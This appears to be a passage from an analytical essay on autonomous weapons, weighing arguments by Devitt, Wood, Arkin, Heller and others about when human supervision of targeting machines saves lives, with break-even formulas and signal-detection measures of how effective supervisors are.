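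Devitt thinks a commander of autonomous systems needs less physical courage than a traditional one, and more patience with details, probabilities and long hours of simulation. The United States may soon need many such commanders. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

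Devitt acknowledges that many studies have failed to link care directives to better outcomes, partly because a dying patient's condition changes in ways that nobody planned for. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to situations they are able to plan for, and that the machine will keep following its instructions. The first point is a good one, but the second is less reassuring. A nurse can notice that a directive no longer fits the patient, but when a machine is out of contact, there may be nobody to notice that its instructions no longer fit the situation.

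A deeper problem with the analogy is that a patient's directive has authority because it concerns the patient's own body, whereas a commander's directive exposes other people to harm without their consent. Devitt discusses a related objection, that commanders risk nothing themselves by signing, and answers that they risk blame and moral injury. Those risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but not a right to decide for others. The analogy fits better for another of Devitt's examples, robots that search underground tunnels for trapped miners, since rescuers can presume that the miners want to be found. For weapons, the directive can show who authorised an attack and why, but the justification has to come from elsewhere. Devitt claims only that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should set out the justification so that others can examine it.

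### Control with nobody watching

Devitt mostly asks how someone can remain responsible. Wood makes the stronger claim that a weapon can stay under meaningful human control even if nobody can guide or recall it after launch.

Wood starts from the idea that machines only carry out processes that people have set up and do not decide anything. In this view, a person controls a tool if they understand it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and can limit the possible results by choosing how to use it. There are many ways to limit what an autonomous weapon can do. A weapon that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. The user can also choose the place and time, require several sensors to agree, or load a list of markings that the weapon must never attack. If the user does this competently, Wood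 says, the weapon extends the user's will, and the user remains the author of whatever it does.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on their machines. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, the commander took that risk knowingly and is accountable for it, much like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing.

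On this view, critics who demand human control over every individual attack are in effect asking for a ban. Their rule would also forbid anti-missile systems that have protected ships and vehicles for decades. Wood adds that an "attack" in the law of war can be a larger operation of many strikes, so a commander who sets limits for the whole operation may already control the attack in the legal sense. This is a fair criticism of campaigners who apply the demand to all weapons, but not of the ICRC's narrower proposal.

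Wood also rejects Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. A thermostat does not adjust for a visitor whose illness makes a cold room dangerous, but its owner still controls it. If the owner forgets about the visitor, the owner is at fault. By the same reasoning, the commander whose munition killed a surrendering soldier in the valley controlled the munition and may have used it badly.

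This puts the blame in a sensible place, but it makes control a very weak requirement. Wood says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over it and is exercising that control criminally. If so, a government that knows a weapon is under meaningful human control still knows very little about whether to allow it. Wood accepts something close to this, describing control as a minimum condition and denying that the argument is a general case for using such weapons. The argument also has large exclusions for a theory about war, since it doesn't cover weapons that go on learning in the field, users who do not understand their weapons, or states that act in bad faith.

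Wood thinks decision-support systems can leave people with less control than an autonomous weapon does, although most people assume these systems are safer because a person makes the final decision. Someone planning an autonomous strike has to think about the whole situation before launch, whereas an analyst who receives a list of recommended targets starts from the machine's answer and may just accept it. Wood calls people who do this "meat-robots pressing buttons". Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens. The contrast is also less clear than Wood suggests, because people planning autonomous strikes use software too. If a program recommends the search area and predicts who will be in it, a commander can defer to a machine long before the weapon is launched.

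### A gun at a supply depot

Suppose the commander of an army depot on the edge of a town expects drone attacks at night. The commander has a radar-guided gun that can fire without approval, and sets four limits on it.

| Limit | What it excludes | What it cannot foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Area: targets within two kilometres of the depot | Aircraft over the town centre | Where stray rounds and wreckage will land |
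| Duration: 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. | Hobby drones and crop sprayers that fly by day | A ceasefire that begins at midnight |
| Target type: small, fast objects heading for the depot | Airliners, helicopters and slow-moving balloons | A medical drone bringing blood to the depot's aid post |
| Number: 20 bursts, then stop and ask an operator | An endless series of mistakes | An attack by 30 drones |

The first three limits depend on predictions about what will be in the sky. The fourth works even if the predictions are wrong, because the gun cannot make more than twenty mistakes before someone has to look. But it still leaves considerable risk. Suppose that each burst is aimed at a different object, and that one in fifty of the objects that fit the profile is harmless. On a night when the gun uses all twenty bursts, the chance that it fires at one or more harmless objects is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about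 33 percent. Over thirty such nights, it would be expected to fire at twelve harmless objects. A commander who renews the same directive every evening accepts this cumulative risk, but may have considered only the risk for a single night.

The one-in-fifty rate can also change. If a hospital starts sending blood by drone every night, the commander's estimate will be out of date until someone reports the change. The commander could add the hospital's drones to a no-strike list, but that would protect them only if staff at the hospital and the depot share information and the gun can recognise the drones in the dark.

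In a real attack, the limit on shots can stop the gun too early. If thirty drones arrive and each burst destroys one, ten are still coming when the gun reaches its limit. American policy requires weapons that cannot finish an engagement within their limits to end it or get further input from an operator. For a gun defending people, ending the engagement may be the most dangerous choice. So although advance limits reduce the need for live supervision, the commander still needs an operator who is awake, informed and able to release more ammunition within seconds.

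The same kinds of limit are less effective for the munition in the valley. The commander had already set a place, a time and a target type, and could add a maximum of three strikes. These limits reduce the number of people the munition can wrongly kill, but they do not help it distinguish a soldier who is attacking from one who has just surrendered.

### When the situation no longer fits the limits

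Many newer weapons recognise targets with software that has learned from examples, and this software can fail in unfamiliar surroundings in ways its users did not expect. Devitt imagines a ground vehicle whose sensor reports with 95 percent confidence that it has found an enemy truck. That figure describes how well the image matches what the software has learned, and it may be a poor guide in fog or when the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels to fool the software. Devitt doubts that engineers can always tell in advance when a system will become untrustworthy. This is a serious problem for Wood's idea of control, which depends on users being able to foresee roughly what the weapon will do.

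Wood proposes to solve this by using several sensors at once. If three sensors each mistake a bulldozer for a tank one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong one time in a thousand. But a bulldozer is heavy and loud and shakes the ground, so if one of Wood's three sensors mistakes it for a tank, the others probably will too. The error rate could then stay close to one in ten. Adding a camera, as Wood suggests, would help because it measures something different, though smoke or a good decoy could defeat it.

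The other answer is testing. The Pentagon requires senior officials to review a weapon again when changes to its software, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what was previously approved. It also requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt. According to Scharre (2023), the revised policy added a geographic limit to the older limit on time but weakened the general standard. The armed forces previously had to "ensure" that weapons would work as intended, and now they need "sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording may just be more honest, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war.

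Even if a weapon works perfectly, its instructions can be out of date by the time it arrives. Tan describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one, or how the commander would answer for any unlawful strike that resulted.

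A well-written directive could settle this case by requiring the swarm to turn back if the formation has broken up. The army would lose its chance to attack the tanks, but nobody would die because of the retreat. More generally, commanders could set the duration of a mission according to how quickly the facts that make a target lawful can change. This rule would justify a good deal of autonomy against missiles and some against tanks, but very little against people, who can surrender in a second. That is close to the ICRC's position. Supporters of advance limits can accept the rule and keep their general view, but they would have to give up most of the anti-personnel weapons it might otherwise allow.

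The most damaging objection is that this view doesn't specify how tight the limits must be. Even an order to attack any hostile soldier in a province for the next month limits the area, duration and type of target. Tan notes that the examples in American policy refer to a "particular" formation or flotilla, which suggests something narrower, but the policy doesn't specify how much narrower. Holland Michel's complaint about controls that nobody is obliged to use also applies here.

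Wood can reply that the order covering a whole province would be reckless, and that the law already requires attackers to take precautions. That is true, but then the duty to take precautions provides the restraint that people expected control to provide. The Lieber Institute analysis recommends minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions, and warns that the flexible American standard may otherwise become a formality. Devitt's directives would help, because a named officer would have to record the one-month limit and explain to investigators why an hour was not enough.

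Limits set in advance could also become a formality themselves. Devitt expects armed forces to build up a library of directives so that later ones take less work, but a tired staff officer might copy last month's limits and change the date. Devitt worries about consent becoming a "box ticking ritual". The best protection against that is probably a reviewer outside the unit who can refuse to approve limits that are too wide.

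## The view that machines should act alone where that saves more lives

If people supervise weapons to prevent wrongful deaths, they have no reason to keep doing so where supervision causes more deaths than it prevents. Supporters of this view accept that conclusion. Most still want people to test a weapon thoroughly before anyone uses it. But they value a person's approval of each shot only for its effect on who lives and dies.

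### Robots without fear or anger

The argument owes most to Arkin, who expects robots to behave better than soldiers in war, though not perfectly. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* relies heavily on a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent of them said they had mistreated non-combatants, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Seventeen percent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants.

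A robot does not act out of anger or revenge, but its most useful advantage may be that it is expendable. A soldier at a checkpoint who cannot tell whether an approaching car carries a bomb may shoot because waiting could be fatal, whereas a robot can wait or drive up to the car and look. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors and to avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) gives one of Arkin's examples, in which a robot pilot spots a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered. The robot holds its fire and later attacks another tank in a more remote place.

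The disturbing Iraq figures don't fit Arkin's proposal very well. They mostly concern attitudes and lesser abuses, not unlawful killing, and they come from a counterinsurgency. Arkin (2015) would keep autonomous weapons out of counterinsurgencies and use them only in intense wars between states, on narrow missions such as clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone. Soldiers would work alongside them and could override them. Arkin therefore supplies the main premise of the third position but doesn't fully accept its conclusion.

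Removing anger also leaves many causes of atrocity in place. Arkin's own list of reasons why people kill civilians includes revenge, but also strategic usefulness and forcing a population to comply. Commanders can adopt those last two aims calmly, and a robot set to kill civilians would not refuse. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) point out that systematic killing has long been associated with some of the darkest episodes in history, and they reject the idea that killing becomes more moral when it is done without emotion.

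### From soldiers to supervisors

To justify letting a robot act alone, one must show that it does better alone than with a person watching it. Showing that robots behave better than soldiers would not be enough. Much of the evidence about frightened soldiers does not apply to an operator in a quiet room, who has little reason to fear death.

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Heller (2023) tries to close this gap by arguing that supervisors have most of the same mental limits as soldiers, and that working with a machine adds more. One is automation bias, which neither expertise nor warnings eliminate. Warnings can even make operators trust the machine too little, so that they override it when it is right. Watching screens for hours is exhausting, but operators who relax will probably make mistakes when they suddenly have to make a decision.

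Heller's best-known case is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the plane was climbing, but the crew ignored this and treated the plane as a descending attacker. It is unclear whether a fully automatic ship would have spared the plane, because a correct altitude reading does not identify an airliner.

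Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, wants "meaningful human certification" instead of human control during battle. People would choose a lawful class of target in advance, when they are rested and have time to think, and establish that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. The process resembles Wood's, but Wood asks whether the user controls the weapon, while Heller asks whether it complies with the law better than the alternative. Heller promises to join the campaign against killer robots if machines fail to meet that standard.

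### Where waiting kills

Among military uses, this view is easiest to support for defence against missiles and drones, as with the warship's gun. *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, notes that a military system may have to act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. In those conditions, requiring a person to approve each shot in practice prevents the system from firing.

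Some critics of autonomous weapons accept part of this view. Sparrow concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually admitted. Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. Ramos opposes them in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

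Rescue is an even simpler case. Suppose a ferry sinks at night and a drone searches the water, dropping a life raft wherever it detects a person. If it has to wait for an operator who is busy with twenty other drones, people may drown. If it mistakes a floating crate for a person, the rescuers lose a raft. Few people would insist on approval for each drop. They might reconsider if the drone had only one raft left, because a mistake could then lead to someone else's death, a problem that arises constantly in ranking casualties.

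### The break-even condition

Whether supervision saves lives overall depends on how often the machine is wrong, how well the supervisor can tell, and what each kind of mistake costs. Supervision helps when

e·c·H > (1 − e)·w·B + D

The left side is the gain from catching errors, where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the supervisor catches, and *H* is the harm that each catch prevents. The right side is the loss from overriding correct decisions and from delay, where *w* is the share of correct decisions that the supervisor overrides, *B* is the benefit lost with each override, and *D* is the harm from delay per decision.

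Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions, and its supervisor catches 60 percent of its errors and wrongly overrides 2 percent of its correct decisions. For now, H and B both equal one life, and delay does no harm. If the machine is wrong 5 percent of the time, the supervisor catches 30 of its 50 errors and spoils 19 of its 950 correct decisions, which does more good than harm. If a better machine is wrong only 1 percent of the time, the same supervisor catches 6 errors and spoils about 20 correct decisions, which does more harm than good. Under these assumptions, the supervisor helps only if the machine's error rate is above about 3.2 percent.

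So a supervisor can begin to do more harm than good without getting any worse at the job. Complacency could strengthen this effect, since operators who trust a reliable machine may catch fewer of its rare errors. However, operators who approve everything also stop overriding its correct decisions, so their only effect is to add delay.

The two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm, and the result is very sensitive to the difference. In this table, B is still one and delay still does no harm.

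| Machine's error rate | Harm avoided per catch (H) | Gain from errors caught | Loss from correct decisions spoiled | Net effect of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 30 | 19 | +11 |
| 1% | 1 | 6 | 19.8 | −13.8 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 60 | 19.8 | +40.2 |

In an attack on a person, H is the death of a civilian, while B may be only a chance to hit a fighter who can be attacked another day. Many people would put H at well over 3.3 times B, and the legal duty to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt also supports a high ratio. If H is ten times B, the machine should act alone only if its error rate is below about 0.33 percent.

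The opposite is often true of the radar-guided gun at the supply depot. If the gun's mistakes destroy hobby drones, while a wrong override lets an attack drone reach a barracks, B is much larger than H, and even a fairly inaccurate gun should fire by itself. If airliners come within range, H could be hundreds of lives, and the gun needs a supervisor.

Whether supervision saves lives also depends on delay. With the 5 percent machine, supervision saves 11 more lives per 1,000 decisions, so the gain disappears if waiting for approval causes one death in every 91 decisions. That could easily happen in the sea rescue, but a ten-minute delay to a planned strike on an empty bridge may do no harm.

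Anyone who accepts the dignity argument will reject this calculation, because it leaves out a wrong done even when the machine selects the right target. Everyone else can still use it to identify which facts they need, though some of those facts are very hard to get.

### Error rates in a real war

Error rates measured in tests may be a poor guide to error rates in battle. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) traced Heller's figure of 94.78 percent accuracy in recognising objects to a company's own material, and the figure of nearly 95 percent certainty in detecting weapons to a promotional video for a product that scans for hidden guns in places like shopping malls and hotels. Even taken at face value, these figures imply error rates of around 5 percent, and at that rate the supervisor in the example is still worth having.

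Schwarz and Renic expect better data and hardware to solve some of the technical problems, but enemies would still look for ways to confuse the machines. Devitt's chapter on who is responsible when teams of people and AI harm civilians gives the example of protesters in San Francisco who immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. An army that finds a similar trick will use it, and the error rate measured in earlier trials will no longer apply.

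Uncertainty of this kind favours supervision more than the average figures suggest. Suppose tests put the error rate at 1 percent, but there is a one-in-ten chance that enemy decoys have raised it to 30 percent. If the tests are right, supervision loses about 14 lives per 1,000 decisions. If the decoys work, the supervisor catches 180 errors and turns 14 correct decisions into errors, for a net gain of 166 lives. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives an average gain of about 4 lives. Leaving aside deaths caused by delay, supervision at these rates can lose at most 20 lives per 1,000 decisions, but it can save hundreds when the machine fails badly.

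This works only if the decoys do not also fool the supervisor. Ramos describes a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they targeted the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. A supervisor who has only the machine's data could easily approve its mistake.

Defenders can fairly ask critics for equally good figures on human error. Heller cites a study in which 59 percent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people not positively identified as combatants. In another experiment, 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers more likely to shoot when they should not have. These are also simulations, so they do not provide a human error rate for war, but they do show that critics cannot assume the rate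 is low.

The error rate is also harder to learn when a machine acts alone. When a supervisor reviews every decision, disagreements with the machine give some warning that conditions have changed. Without a supervisor, someone would have to check a sample of decisions afterwards. A rescue service can often do this because it finds out who survived, but an army may never learn who was in a vehicle it destroyed behind enemy lines.

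### One mistake in every copy

A thousand drones running the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas soldiers in the same company often make different ones. Devitt warns that AI will amplify "at speed and scale" whatever people build into it, including their neglect. If engineers spend most of their time teaching software to recognise military targets and little on protected objects, every copy will be poor at detecting what it must not hit. Devitt also describes a medical model trained during the Covid pandemic on scans of patients who were standing or lying down. The sicker patients were more often lying down, so the model learned to predict serious illness from a person's position, and it would have made the same error in every hospital that installed it.

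A fault shared by many machines can concentrate their errors in a single night without changing the average number of errors. Suppose an army launches 500 drones a night with an error rate of 1 percent. If the errors are independent, about five drones will hit the wrong target each night. If the errors come from one shared fault that appears only in certain weather, there might be none for 99 nights and then 500 on the hundredth, which is still an average of five a night. If that weather has a 1 percent chance of occurring on any night, there is about a 60 percent chance that it will not occur during fifty nights of trials, and the fault would not show up in the trials.

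This makes catching an error more valuable. A supervisor who sees the first drone turn towards a row of farm trailers can stop that strike and have the other 499 recalled, so H may include all the strikes that would have followed. That is a good reason to keep someone watching a fleet even if it does better alone on average. But the attacks must be spread out over time, and the supervisor must be able to halt them all. If all the drones strike within the same minute, the supervisor may save nobody.

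People also share faults. Heller describes research in which experienced naval air-defence officers had the same biases as trainees. Machines may be easier to correct, because one software update can fix every copy once someone has discovered the fault, while Heller finds no evident way to train soldiers out of the biases that matter most in combat.

### Is there a duty to automate?

Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, suggests that if autonomous weapons would save civilians, there may be a "moral imperative" to use them, and compares this with Human Rights Watch's support for precision-guided munitions in cities. Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, in *Taming the Killer Robot*, go further and argue that duty, and not only good results, makes using autonomous weapons obligatory in some scenarios. They think a ban would be an ethical mistake because it would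 delay weapons that could make war less cruel and might drive development into secret programmes. Their argument relies on democratic armed forces testing new weapons thoroughly, which they think those forces will do because of their own tactical needs.

Schwarz objects that people made the same moral claim for drones. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, Schwarz says that more than a decade of drone warfare has not clearly reduced civilian casualties, because convenient weapons make governments readier to use force. As a hypothetical example, if a new weapon halves the civilian deaths per strike but its owner carries out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) refers to studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can send autonomous systems instead of troops. Neither source gives a measured effect for autonomous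 weapons. However, the break-even condition takes the number of decisions as fixed, so it would miss any increase.

Arkin replies that peace is always better and that the argument applies only once restraint has failed. This does not answer Schwarz's point that the weapons make restraint more likely to fail. A better reply is that supervision would not solve the problem. As *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, remotely piloted drones already let one side kill without risk to itself, even though they have human operators. On this reply, if the weapons make it easier to resort to force, that is a reason to limit the weapons or the wars rather than to make someone approve each shot.

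That reply is mostly right, but it leaves out one effect of supervision. An operator can review only so many strikes in a day, so requiring approval limits the number of strikes even if the operator never refuses one. Removing the operator removes that limit. In rescue work this is welcome, because services can then search for more people.

Heller also accuses the critics of a double standard. Schwarz and Renic call the belief that machines will behave better than soldiers "an article of faith", and Heller answers that their confidence in people is equally a matter of faith. Heller's prediction can at least be tested. But testing it on a battlefield could harm civilians if it is wrong, so the evidence has to come first from trials and from places with few civilians.

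*Programmed to Obey* (2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do, because the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. A soldier may spare an enemy who is asleep or plainly terrified. Under the break-even condition, a supervisor who did this would count as having spoiled a correct decision, but many people would call it mercy. Heller thinks that sparing lawful targets has unintended consequences that make war less humane overall, and that compassion comes with bias and anger. That may be true of soldiers in combat, but it is less convincing for a remote supervisor, who could be allowed to cancel attacks but not to add any.

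Any duty to automate would therefore depend heavily on where the machine is used. A navy may already have a duty to give its sailors a gun that fires automatically at missiles on the open sea, but an army that wants to send armed robots into a town cannot claim the same duty without evidence of how they behave there. Arkin supports a moratorium on deployment until researchers can show that the technology would protect civilians better, and would accept a ban if they cannot.

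## What makes supervision effective and how to measure it

All three positions depend on what a supervisor adds. Measuring this requires comparing what happens under supervision with what the machine would have done alone.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective supervision by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Similarly, the EU's data protection authority, the EDPS (2025), looks for a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". By these definitions, an officer who approves every strike provides no effective supervision, even if the rules require the approval.

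Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly difficult ways for a supervisor to reduce harm. The first is to take over when the machine fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The second is to spot and override individual wrong outputs. The third is to make the person and machine together do better than either would alone, which is hardest because the supervisor must also leave the machine's correct decisions in place. The supervisor who caught 6 of a machine's 10 errors but spoiled 20 correct decisions could detect errors and still made the overall result worse.

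### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that supervisors are effective if and only if they have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role.

Supervisors need controls that can change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A triage supervisor could have only a pseudo-option without knowing it. Suppose a program sends its ranking of casualties straight to a helicopter crew while a doctor at headquarters reviews the same list. If the doctor moves a soldier with a bleeding leg to the top after the crew has loaded someone else and left, the correction has no effect. In other cases, people may sense that they have no real choice. In a drone-supervision experiment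 described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash.

A supervisor may be able to veto strikes and still lack the information needed to judge them. Suppose an officer sees only a still picture of a truck and a confidence score of 94 percent, both supplied by the software that chose the truck. If families are hiding under the canvas, nothing on the screen shows it. The officer can refuse the strike, but has no more reason to refuse it than the previous one.

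Supervisors lack the self-control that effective supervision requires when they are exhausted or when their work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. A reflex can still count as self-controlled, for example when someone slams a stop button as a factory robot swings towards a worker. Problems with a supervisor's intentions are harder to notice. A commander who wants a target destroyed and also has to approve the strike has conflicting roles, and an ambulance manager whose bosses care only about average response times may not look hard for patients whom the software has ranked too low.

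Sterz and colleagues think the first three conditions are also conditions for moral responsibility. If they are right, the officer who could not have known about the families was a poor safeguard and, for the same reason, is hard to justify blaming.

The conditions are deliberately vague about how much power or information is enough. They are useful for working out why supervision failed or where it might fail, but not for determining whether a supervisor who seems to meet all four catches nine errors in ten or only one in ten.

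### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes measuring the effectiveness of supervision with signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse tasks such as spotting an aircraft on a noisy radar screen. Here the "signal" is an error by the machine. Overriding an error is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and overriding a correct decision is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of the machine's errors that the supervisor overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its correct decisions that the supervisor overrides.

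Two separate things determine these rates. Sensitivity is how well the supervisor can tell errors from correct decisions. The threshold is how much evidence of an error the supervisor needs before stepping in, or, as the tutorial WISE's *Signal Detection* puts it, the minimum level of internal certainty. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A supervisor with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02 has a d′ of 0.25 − (−2.05), or about 2.3. Someone who overrides decisions at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is 0.

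The standard model assumes that the apparent evidence of error follows a bell curve for correct decisions, and a curve of the same width but centered d′ standard deviations higher for wrong ones. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. This table shows the same supervisor, always with a d′ of 2.3, reviewing 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong.

| When the supervisor steps in | Errors caught (of 50) | Errors missed | Correct decisions overridden (of 950) |
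|---|---|---|---|
| On weak evidence | 42 | 8 | 95 |
| On moderate evidence | 30 | 20 | 19 |
| Only on strong evidence | 20 | 30 | 5 |

A force that reports only that its supervisors catch 42 errors in 50 has therefore given half of the result. Ordering supervisors to be more careful will probably move them up the table without making them better at recognising errors. To get better at that, they need better information, more training or more time.

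The best threshold depends on the harm each mistake does. If a missed error and a wrong override are equally bad, the supervisor does best by waiting for strong evidence, which gives a net gain of 15. If a missed error is ten times worse, weak evidence is enough, and the gain is 325 in units of one wrong override. The general rule, adapted from a formula in Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, is to step in when the evidence is at least

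(1 − e)·B / (e·H)

times as likely to appear if the machine is wrong as if it is right, with *e*, *B* and *H* as in the break-even condition. For equal harms, this ratio is 19 if the machine is wrong 5 percent of the time, and 99 if it is wrong 1 percent of the time.

So supervisors should demand stronger evidence before overriding their machines as the machines improve. The supervisor who did more harm than good with the machine that erred 1 percent of the time had kept the old threshold. If missed errors and wrong overrides were equally harmful, the same person, with the same d′ but the best threshold, would catch about two of the ten errors and wrongly override about one of the 990 correct decisions. Supervision would help slightly, though even a little harm from delay could cancel the benefit. Real supervisors seldom know the machine's error rate, let alone calculate the best threshold,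 so they are unlikely to adjust theirs well.

A d′ of 2.3 may also be optimistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29 percent of two-point errors on the rating scale and 55 percent of four-point errors. Judging teaching is not much like judging a strike, but the experts were looking for mistakes in their own field.

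Langer and colleagues extend the method to unfair outputs, which requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Reviewing cases one at a time can miss unfairness. With a biased triage program like the one French describes, each ranking may look reasonable on its own, so a medic who sees one casualty at a time has almost no sensitivity to the bias. Someone has to compare hundreds of rankings to find it.

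### The person's share in the decision

A different measure concerns how much of the final action comes from the person at all. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a supervisor's causal responsibility as

H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final action, and Y is what the automation measured, concluded and recommended. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certainty. The score is the share of the uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. It is 0 if Y always determines Z, and 1 if knowing Y does not help predict Z. "Responsibility" here means causal responsibility.

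Suppose a program recommends striking half of the vehicles it examines and sparing the other half, and an officer follows 95 percent of each kind of recommendation. Before anyone knows the recommendation, the action is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(Z) is one bit. Once the recommendation is known, there is still a 5 percent chance that the officer will do the opposite:

H(Z | Y) = −0.05·log₂(0.05) − 0.95·log₂(0.95) ≈ 0.29

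The officer's score is therefore about 0.29. If the officer follows 99 percent of the recommendations, it falls to about 0.08.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a model weapon whose operator can always override it. Even so, the operator's score falls below 20 percent once the automation's d′ for telling targets from other objects is more than double the operator's, and it is close to zero once the automation's d′ is more than triple. This assumes a rational operator who shares the designers' priorities. In the model, the score is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only stop it, because the operator has the same information either way, though the model leaves out time pressure. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

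A higher score can reflect random disagreement rather than better supervision. Suppose the program is wrong 5 percent of the time. One officer overrides 5 percent of its recommendations at random, which in 1,000 cases corrects two or three of the 50 errors and spoils about 47 correct recommendations. A second officer, with the 60 percent hit rate and 2 percent false-alarm rate, corrects 30 errors and spoils 19 correct recommendations. If their overrides are split equally between recommendations to strike and to spare, both officers score between 0.28 and 0.29. The first officer could raise the score to 1 by deciding every case with a coin toss. Random disagreement makes the action harder to predict from the program's recommendation, and the formula counts all of that unpredictability as the person's contribution.

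In a laboratory experiment, Douer and Meyer asked 60 students to identify defective factory items by the length of a rectangle on a screen, with advice from a system. Some students saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart, which limited their own d′ for finding defects to 1. The better of the two advisory systems had a d′ of 2.3. When these students used that system, they should have relied on it almost entirely, which would have given them a responsibility score of 12 percent, but they scored 46 percent. Their d′ with its help was only 2.0, so they would have found defects better by always following its advice.

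A low score can mislead too. If a machine is wrong 1 percent of the time, a perfect supervisor overrides only those errors and scores about 0.08. A careless supervisor who presses the wrong button once in a hundred cases gets the same score. The score is an average over all decisions, but supervision matters most in the few that the machine gets wrong. The score also depends on conditions staying stable, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge, and in a war they rarely do. It is probably most useful for checking official descriptions of what supervisors do. A government whose officers score 0.08 should not say that its software merely assists them, but it still needs their hit and false-alarm rates to know whether they supervise well.

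### Designing the supervisor's job

The best evidence is for having people judge a case before they see the machine's advice. People who see a machine's answer first tend to notice information that fits it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks any tie. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and a person decides, using 10 datasets with over 41,000 human judgments on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. The procedure with separate judgments was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, and needed the tiebreaker in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. The researchers reconstructed it from judgments people had already made without advice rather than running a live trial, and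 none of the datasets was military.

When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than the usual arrangement, in which a person decides with the AI's advice, because the tiebreaker often made the same mistake as the AI. It still did better overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. Per 100 cases, it saved roughly eight correct AI decisions that an advised person would have wrongly overridden, and let through nearly three AI errors that an advised person would have caught. If a missed error does more than about three times the harm of a wrong override, the procedure is worse than ordinary advice. Wrongful strikes on people would probably exceed that threshold, as they did under the break-even condition.

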